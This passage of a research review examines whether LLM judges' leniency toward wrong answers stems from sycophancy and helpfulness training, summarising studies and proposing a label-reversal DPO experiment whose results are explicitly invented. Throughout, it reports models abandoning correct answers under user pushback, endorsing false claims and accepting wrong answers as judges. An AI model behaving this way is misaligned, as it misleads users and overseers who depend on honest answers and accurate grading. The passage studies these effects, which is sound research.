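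The objection is weaker for simple questions and larger models. The base models in AlDahoul and Zaki's comparison, which had 24 to 70 billion parameters, put nearly all of their probability on "true" or "false" and could partly distinguish true statements from false ones. But Laubrock's Gemma 3 base models put only 18–32% of their probability on those two words, so researchers have to check this ability for each model and task.

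A study of leniency can respond in three ways:

- It can exclude checkpoints that fail validity checks, including scrambled answers and answers with an obvious fault.
- It can give every checkpoint both a shared prompt and one adapted to it, and accept a difference only if both prompts show it.
- It can start from the SFT checkpoint, which already follows instructions, and measure what preference training adds. This avoids the objection but misses what SFT did, which was most of the change in the verdicts described here.

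Fine-tuning copies of one base model on different sets of conversations, as Laubrock did, would also cover SFT, because every copy would learn to answer such questions.

### False accepts across the stages

No study seems to have measured a judge's false-accept rate on the same set of answers at each stage of training, from the base model through SFT to preference training. This is the most important measurement still missing for testing whether leniency comes from training.

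Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) came closest in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as judges of answers to nine benchmarks with known solutions. After training, the models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. But training also raised their accuracy at solving the problems, by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, so the wrong answers that remained probably came from harder questions and were more difficult to spot.

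Answers by other model families give a fairer test, and there the trained judges did better. This is some evidence against a general increase in leniency, though not a strong one. Lu and colleagues' main measure is based on precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. In the notation used earlier,

precision = θH / (θH + (1 − θ)F).

Precision rises whenever H grows by a larger factor than F. If half of the answers are right and a judge moves from H = 0.6 and F = 0.3 to H = 0.9 and F = 0.4, its precision rises from 67% to 69% even though it accepts more wrong answers. The training was also mainly reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the comparison included no checkpoints between the base and final models.

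*VERA* (2026) does separate two later stages, instruction tuning and DPO, in models trained specifically as judges. Accuracy changed by at most 0.79% between them. However, these models were trained to grade well, not to please users. Stable accuracy also doesn't rule out a shift in leniency, as the invented judges A and B showed.

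## Experiments that change the training data

To find out what causes a change in behaviour, an experimenter can train copies of one checkpoint on data that differ in a single respect, as Laubrock did with labelled judgments. If the copies behave differently, the cause is either that one difference or chance variation between training runs. Comparing released checkpoints cannot identify the cause, because developers alter several things at each stage.

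### How preference training could reward agreement

In a 2023 study, Anthropic looked for a cause of sycophancy in the choices of the people who compare answers. It used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a regression to predict from these labels which answer the annotator had preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

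The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on replies to users with mistaken beliefs. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

More recent evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is weak and varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable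 answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the condition under which training turns such a preference into behaviour. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by a weight e^(βr), where r is the reward for that reply and β is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Let g be 1 for a reply that agrees with a user's false claim and 0 for any other reply. The share of agreeing replies then changes by

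Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Z is the average weight and Cov is the covariance, both over the replies that the model would give before this training. Agreement increases exactly when agreeing replies tend to have larger weights than the others. If p is the share of agreeing replies before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and other replies, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

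Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and the average weights are 3 for agreeing and 1 for correcting. Then Z is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, the change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 / 1.4 = 0.23, and agreement rises to 43%. If the weights are swapped, agreement falls to 8%. If the model agreed only 1% of the time, the original weights would raise agreement to just 2.9%, so a model that is already sure of the facts changes little.

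The average reward alone doesn't always predict whether optimisation will raise or lower agreement. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing replies earn 0 and 10% earn 5. Agreeing replies have the lower average reward, 0.5, and weak optimisation (β = 0.1) reduces agreement from 20% to 19.4%. Strong optimisation (β = 1) raises it to 59%, because the few replies that earn 5 get very large weights.

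When the researchers scored agreeing and correcting replies with public reward models, the agreeing replies earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Under the theory, preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy overall, as it did in some of the pipelines described earlier.

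The same formula applies if g stands for accepting a wrong answer. But it applies to each prompt separately, so we can't use it to predict how rewarding agreement in conversation affects grading unless the effect carries over to grading prompts.

### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues found that sycophancy can carry over in this way. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected without naming an alternative, in one of 11 ways ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophancy rate, the share of right answers that became wrong, was 12.5% for OLMo 3 7B after SFT and 31.6% after DPO.

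Nearly half of the DPO data came from delta learning, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer to each of 125,000 prompts and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models. Training the SFT checkpoint only on the delta-learning pairs raised its rate to 38.1%, while training it only on the GPT-4.1 pairs raised it to 21.1%.

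Blank and colleagues found no visible sycophancy in the data that could explain this. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't abandon a right answer in any of them. Claude Sonnet 5 rated how much each answer endorsed the user's view, and found agreement in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

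A bias towards agreement in the labels is therefore an unlikely cause here. The covariance condition could still hold, because DPO's implicit reward may be higher for giving way on prompts unlike those in the data. The effect seems to come from many pairs that each contribute a little. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a probe linked most closely to the behaviour did little to reduce it, while training on a random 75,000 delta-learning pairs was enough to raise the rate to 31.1%.

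#### Reversing the labels

The most informative control swapped the labels, so that training favoured Qwen3-0.6B's answers over Qwen3-32B's. The rate was 0.6% with the swapped labels, compared with 35% (main text) or 38.1% (detailed results) with the original labels.

Both students trained on the same prompts and the same amount of data, with answers by the same two models, so the topics, exposure to Qwen's writing and further training in general cannot explain the difference. It must depend on which answers the training favoured. Comparing the students only with the SFT checkpoint could not have ruled out that any extra DPO makes a model give in more often.

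The reversed labels also damaged the model, so the 0.6% figure does not show that it had become a reliable assistant. Its accuracy on the full set of questions was 39.3%, compared with 56.3% for the SFT checkpoint, partly because a fifth of its replies contained no readable answer. Nor had it become firm in general, since it still switched 81.7% of the time when the user named a wrong answer.

#### Fifteen more students

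To find out what the student was learning, the researchers trained 15 new students on answers by different pairs of models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. They predicted each student's rate from

ln(s_C / s_R),

where s_C is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred answers and s_R that of the model that wrote the rejected ones. The logarithm comes from DPO itself. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log of how much likelier the first model is to write a given answer. The ratio of sycophancy rates is a rough substitute for that quantity. It accounted for 76% of the variation between students (R² = 0.76).

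The table shows four pairs, each trained in both directions. The writers' own sycophancy rates are in brackets.

| Preferred answers by | Rejected answers by | Log-ratio | Student's sycophancy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | +3.12 | 38.1% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | −3.12 | 0.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | +0.62 | 22.2% | 57.3% |
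| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.62 | 5.1% | 53.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | +0.54 | 17.9% | 55.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | −0.54 | 11.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | +0.23 | 6.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | −0.23 | 24.5% | 57.5% |

In most pairs, the more sycophantic writer was also the larger and more capable one, so the student could have been learning something else that comes with ability. The OLMo 2 pair is evidence against this, because its smaller model is the more sycophantic one, and favouring that model's answers made the student more sycophantic too. But in the last pair, favouring Qwen3-14B doubled the student's rate of sycophancy, even though that model is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, so some other difference between the writers must matter as well.

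The regression also depends heavily on one writer, Qwen3-0.6B. Refitting it to the published rates gives almost the same R², 0.77, but leaving out the six pairs that include Qwen3-0.6B lowers it to about 0.18. The log-ratio may therefore be a poor guide when the two writers are similar. The label-reversal result doesn't depend on this regression.

Training on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers had a larger effect than imitating the preferred ones. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone raised the rate to only 21.3%, while six other methods that also use the rejected answers raised it to between 32% and 45%.

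### Why preference training can seem to add little

These results appear to conflict with the conclusion of Yang and colleagues that preference training adds little sycophancy, since both teams tested OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. One reason is that the rebuttals in SycEval, the benchmark closest to this test, always name an alternative answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that did so:

| Checkpoint | Gives way to a bare objection | Gives way when the user names a wrong answer |
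|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3, DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3, DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3, DPO with new answers by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | 27.0% | 59.7% |

OLMo 3 gave way almost every time the user's objection named an answer, both before and after DPO, so the increase could not have shown up with objections of that kind.

The other reason is that the effect of preference training depends on the answers it uses. Training on Tülu 3's official preference data, whose answers came from many different models, slightly reduced sycophancy. Training the same SFT checkpoint on the same prompts, but with new answers from the two Qwen models, more than doubled the sycophancy rate under bare objections. The average effect over a few released pipelines can therefore be near zero even if some preference data have a large effect. The same could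 be true of leniency.

Yang and colleagues also measured behaviour when giving advice and agreement with opinions, neither of which this experiment covered. The two studies are compatible if preference training can greatly increase one kind of sycophancy without being the main source of sycophancy overall.

### Training models to be warm

Developers also train models to be friendly, which is closer to the everyday meaning of helpfulness training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effects on five assistants, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026; preprint 2025). GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy, and the researchers fine-tuned each assistant on the rewritten replies.

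The warm models had higher error rates than the originals on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, lower than the 10 to 30 points in the abstract. When the user also stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Only about 4 of those points are extra sycophancy, since the warm models were already less accurate without the stated belief.

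General loss of ability is an unlikely explanation, because scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model's knowledge score dropped. To test whether the fine-tuning itself was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the original models' to 3 points above.

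In this comparison, cold rewriting might improve accuracy and so hide damage from the fine-tuning. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* by fine-tuning models on replies from the same kind of conversations without changing their tone. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either the original or the warm replies. On a test of honesty under pressure, its score fell from 50% to 34% with the original replies and to 42% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

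Their results don't settle whether warmth increases sycophancy. On their sycophancy test, the models already sided with the user about 94–96% of the time before this training, which left almost no room for an increase. Their fine-tuning also used nearly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues used, so it may have damaged the models more. An experiment on leniency would need copies of the model trained on unchanged replies, as well as copies trained on warm replies and on cold ones.

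### Grading rubrics as a training signal

A judge's instructions can also make another model more agreeable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the researchers chose 20 values that might lead a judge to favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one rewarding it and one rewarding its opposite. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

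The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric, using the judge's scores as the reward. They then measured how often each copy agreed with users when it should have corrected or questioned them.

| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewards the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral judge | 37.89% |
| Rewards the opposite | 36.93% |

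The difference between the two kinds of rubric was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000. This consistency is good evidence that the rubrics caused the difference. As with the reversed labels, training in the opposite direction also controls for the general effects of further training.

The average effect is small, though, given that the 20 values were chosen to produce it and some of the rubrics explicitly rewarded agreement. With 20 values picked at random, the difference was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so an ordinary rubric doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic.

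### From agreeing with users to grading answers

The rubric experiment tests the reverse of inherited leniency and shows that a judge's standards can make the model it trains more agreeable. If both effects exist, a lenient judge could help train another lenient judge.

These experiments show that sycophancy can transfer from one model to another through preference data, and that training can affect behaviour on prompts very different from the training examples. Both findings make inherited leniency more plausible, but none of the experiments measured how the trained models grade other models' answers, so they don't test whether sycophancy in conversation carries over to grading.

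The closest result is in Anthropic's 2023 study, which asked assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. Their comments were more positive when the user claimed to like or have written the text, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. For arguments, this difference grew during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. But the study did not compare the model with a copy trained on a different reward. It also measured deference to the user's opinion, so a model that praised every argument equally, however bad, would score zero.

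## An experiment that could trace leniency to helpfulness and sycophancy training

The proposed experiment would train copies of one model to be more or less agreeable, then test them as judges. It would reverse labels, as in the studies of preference data, and measure c and d′ on answers whose correctness is known. All of its results below are invented.

### Training data that differ only in their labels

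Every copy starts from the same SFT checkpoint, such as OLMo 3 7B's, and goes through DPO on the same 100,000 pairs of answers. The copies form five groups, or arms, which differ only in which answer in each pair is labeled "preferred".

Half of the pairs are opinion pairs, in which a user states a belief or shows some work, and one answer agrees while the other disagrees. The user is right in half of these pairs, so the preferred answer is true half of the time in all five arms. If users were always wrong, the agreeable arm would also learn to prefer false answers, which could damage its ability to grade.

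The rest are usefulness pairs. The user asks for something without stating a belief or showing any work. Both answers are accurate, but one does more of what the user asked for.

| Arm | Preferred in opinion pairs | Preferred in usefulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Random | Random |
| Agreeable | The answer that agrees | Random |
| Reversed | The answer that disagrees | Random |
| Helpful | Random | The more useful answer |
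| Combined | The answer that agrees | The more useful answer |

The helpful arm separates the effect of helpfulness from that of sycophancy, and the combined arm shows whether the two effects add up. Random labels give a model nothing consistent to learn, so the neutral copies may stay closer to the starting checkpoint than the others. The reversed arm, which trains models to contradict users even when they are right, controls for this difference. If any consistent preference training made a judge more lenient, c would fall in the reversed arm too.

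The same model should write both answers in each pair, at the same length, and half of the agreeing answers and half of the disagreeing answers should have a warm tone. If two models of unequal ability write the answers, reversing the labels also teaches the student to write like the weaker model, as happened when Blank and colleagues trained students to prefer Qwen3-0.6B's answers.

The writer's instructions also need testing. When Blank and colleagues told OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint that it was "extremely sycophantic", it abandoned correct answers only 0.8 percentage points more often. When they told it to yield to social pressure and change its answer if someone disputed it, the rate rose by 16 points. The instructions should therefore describe the exact behaviour, such as confirming the user's claim in the first sentence.

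Each arm has eight training runs with different random seeds, which set the order of the data and other chance elements. Every arm uses the same eight seeds, so runs with the same seed see the same pairs in the same order. This is a lot of training but not unusual, since Blank and colleagues trained more than 40 students of this size, many on smaller sets of pairs.

### What the copies grade

The main test has 400 questions with an answer key or unit tests. Each question comes with one right and one wrong answer, written by models unrelated to the starting checkpoint and to the writer of the training pairs. The two answers are about the same length and sound equally confident.

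The grading prompt contains no named author, no opinion and no description of the user, because even a description can change a model's behaviour. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, while a profile of someone else had little effect.

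Every copy grades every answer under three fixed prompts: a minimal one, a detailed one and one with a reference answer. Each prompt is shown with the accept and reject options in both orders. The copy replies with a letter because a model trained to agree with people might favour words such as "yes" and "correct" whatever it was grading.

The researchers read the log-odds of the two letters instead of sampling a verdict, and count an answer as accepted when the log-odds favour acceptance. They therefore don't have to choose a sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Cacioli expected temperature to change only the criterion, but it also changed sensitivity.

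In the first of two smaller tests, the copies compare the right and wrong answers side by side, in both orders. The second tests for self-preference by having the copies grade wrong answers written by the starting checkpoint alongside other models' wrong answers to the same questions. All the copies descend from that checkpoint, so its answers should resemble their own. New answers from each copy would be closer still, but their difficulty could differ between arms.

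### The main estimate

The main estimate is the change in criterion on the outside models' answers:

Δc = c(agreeable arm) − c(neutral arm).

The researchers calculate this difference for each prompt and seed, then average the results. A negative value means the agreeable copies are more lenient. The researchers also report Δd′, the corresponding difference in sensitivity, and make the same comparison for the other arms.

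The table gives two possible results. The neutral arm is the same in both.

| Result | Arm | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Neutral | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| First | Agreeable | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| First | Reversed | 72% | 14% | 1.66 | +0.25 |
| First | Helpful | 82% | 21% | 1.72 | −0.05 |
| Second | Agreeable | 66% | 34% | 0.82 | 0.00 |
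| Second | Reversed | 68% | 33% | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| Second | Helpful | 80% | 21% | 1.65 | −0.02 |

In the first result, the main estimate is −0.43 and d′ barely changes. The reversed arm moves the other way and the helpful arm hardly moves, which is evidence that the leniency is inherited and comes from sycophancy training.

In the second result, the agreeable copies accept just as many wrong answers but also reject more right ones. The main estimate is zero and d′ has halved, which means these copies are less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The reversed copies show the same decline, so learning to agree is not the cause.

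Real results will probably fall between these two, with changes in both c and d′. The formulas are then less reliable, because training may also change how much the spread of the evidence differs between right and wrong answers. Cacioli found the spreads more unequal in two instruction-tuned models than in a base model.

The recorded log-odds allow a check that does not assume equal spreads. The researchers adjust the agreeable copies' threshold until those copies accept 80% of the right answers, as the neutral copies do. In the first result, they would raise the threshold, and the share of wrong answers accepted would fall back to about 20%. In the second, they would have to lower it, and the copies would accept about 51% of the wrong answers.

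### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Unless the table says otherwise, the predictions compare the agreeable arm with the neutral one.

| Explanation | Main test | Where else it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency from sycophancy training | c falls, d′ stays about the same | c rises in the reversed arm |
| Leniency from helpfulness training | No change | c falls in the helpful and combined arms |
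| Preference training of any kind | c falls | c falls equally in the reversed arm |
| Lost ability | d′ falls | Side-by-side comparisons become less accurate |
| Deference | No change | Verdicts follow an opinion added to the prompt |
| Self-preference | No change | c falls only on the starting checkpoint's answers |
| Position bias | Little change after averaging both option orders | Verdicts depend on the order of options or answers |
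| Prompt wording | c changes under one prompt only | The change disappears under the other two prompts |
| A habit of saying yes | c falls | c falls as much on questions unrelated to quality |
| Real quality | No change | Nowhere, because every arm grades the same answers |

The first row depends on the reversed arm. If c fell in the agreeable arm but stayed at zero in the reversed one, the evidence that sycophancy training was the cause would be weaker. It could still be the cause, since a model that rarely agrees with users has little room to become less agreeable.

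### Checks on the training and the test

The researchers should first check that the training worked. On new conversations, sycophancy should rise in the agreeable arm, fall in the reversed arm and stay about the same in the helpful arm. If it changes much in the helpful arm, the experiment has not separated helpfulness training from sycophancy training. Like Yao and colleagues, the researchers should measure how far a user's claim moves the log-odds as well as how often answers change.

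As a positive control, one additional prompt tells the copies to give every answer the benefit of the doubt. If this prompt does not lower c, the test may be unable to detect leniency, and finding no difference between the arms would mean little.

To measure drift, the copies also answer questions unrelated to approval, such as whether a text mentions a date, using the same letters and layout. If c on these questions fell by 0.40 in the agreeable arm, only about 0.03 of the 0.43 would be specific to grading. The judge would still pass too many wrong answers, but because of a broader tendency to answer yes.

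The researchers should fix the prompts, exclusions and decision rules before training any copies. AlDahoul and Zaki ran each of their studies from a frozen package with dated rules and then reran the analysis independently. They left retraining with and without the suspected data, the decisive test of their finding, for future work.

#### Dose and response

If sycophancy causes leniency, models trained to be more sycophantic should also be more lenient. To test this, the experiment would train further copies on opinion pairs in which the agreeing answer is preferred 60% or 75% of the time, compared with 50% in the neutral arm and 100% in the agreeable one. Changing the number of pairs should also affect sycophancy. In Blank and colleagues' data, the sycophancy rate rose from 14.3% after 10,000 pairs to 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. But changing the labels is better because it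 keeps the total amount of training the same.

The 60% dose is close to what real preference data contain. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, compared with 59% in Anthropic's data and 52% in Community Alignment. If c changed in proportion to the labels, a 60% dose would produce a fifth of the full shift in the first result, or about −0.09. Sycophancy training could therefore cause some leniency but explain little of it in an ordinary assistant.

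A smooth relation between sycophancy and leniency would not prove that sycophancy causes the leniency, because the labels might affect conversation and grading separately. Stronger evidence would be that, among copies trained on the same labels, the more sycophantic ones were also more lenient. Eight runs per dose would detect this relation only if it were strong.

### How many wrong answers the test needs

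Suppose both arms accept about 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, and the test has n of each. The standard error of the difference in c is then about 1.43/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% level, the shift must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

n ≈ (2.8 × 1.43 / Δc)² ≈ 16 / Δc².

This estimate treats the two arms' verdicts as independent, but both arms grade the same answers, and copies of one checkpoint will often make the same mistakes. The resulting correlation reduces the error in the difference between the arms. If the correlation is 0.5, half as many answers are enough.

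| Shift in c | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers needed, independent verdicts | Wrong answers needed, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 20% → 23% | 1,600 | 800 |
| −0.2 | 20% → 26% | 400 | 200 |
| −0.3 | 20% → 29% | 180 | 90 |

The test needs the same number of right answers. Grading each answer under three prompts does not triple the sample, because a judge that wrongly accepts an answer under one prompt will often accept it under another.

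Adding more answers cannot remove the variation between training runs. If c varies between runs of the same arm with a standard deviation of 0.10, the smallest detectable shift would be about 0.2 with eight runs per arm and 400 wrong answers, assuming a correlation of 0.5. With only three runs per arm, it would be about 0.27. The 0.10 is a guess, so a few pilot runs of the neutral arm should come first to estimate it.

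Detecting a shift of −0.09, the estimate for realistic preference data, would require about 2,000 wrong answers with independent verdicts, and many more runs. Estimating the shift from the whole dose-response curve would be more practical.

### What would still be uncertain

Because the experiment starts from an SFT checkpoint, it could miss leniency learned earlier, a real possibility given how much sycophancy Yang and colleagues found by that stage. If all five arms gave the same result, preference training on these data would be an unlikely cause, but SFT could still be one. Researchers could test SFT by fine-tuning some copies of a base model on agreeing answers and others on disagreeing answers to the same prompts.

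Style is harder to rule out. Even with matched length and tone, answers that agree probably contain more affirmations and fewer qualifications than answers that disagree, and a copy may learn these habits instead of agreement itself. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may similarly differ in more than warmth. Repeating the experiment with answers written by another model would rule out the first writer's quirks, but not features that nearly all agreeing answers share.

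The same copies could test whether training explains the leniency that Gupta and colleagues found when they told judges what a verdict would lead to. If a preference for agreement causes that leniency, the same notices about consequences should lower c more in the agreeable arm than in the neutral one.

A result from one 7-billion-parameter model may not hold for larger models or those trained in another way. AlDahoul and Zaki found that two training recipes had different effects on the same base model, so the experiment needs at least a second starting checkpoint from another developer. Training dozens of copies of a much larger model would be expensive. A cheaper test would push the model's activations in a direction linked to sycophancy while it grades, without changing its weights. When Yang and colleagues did this in conversation, Tülu 3's sycophancy score rose from 21.5 to 41.8 out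 of 100, while OLMo 3's only rose from 27.2 to 28.0. If the same push lowered c in a large judge without reducing d′, that would be some evidence that leniency and sycophancy are linked at that size, though it wouldn't show that training had created the link.
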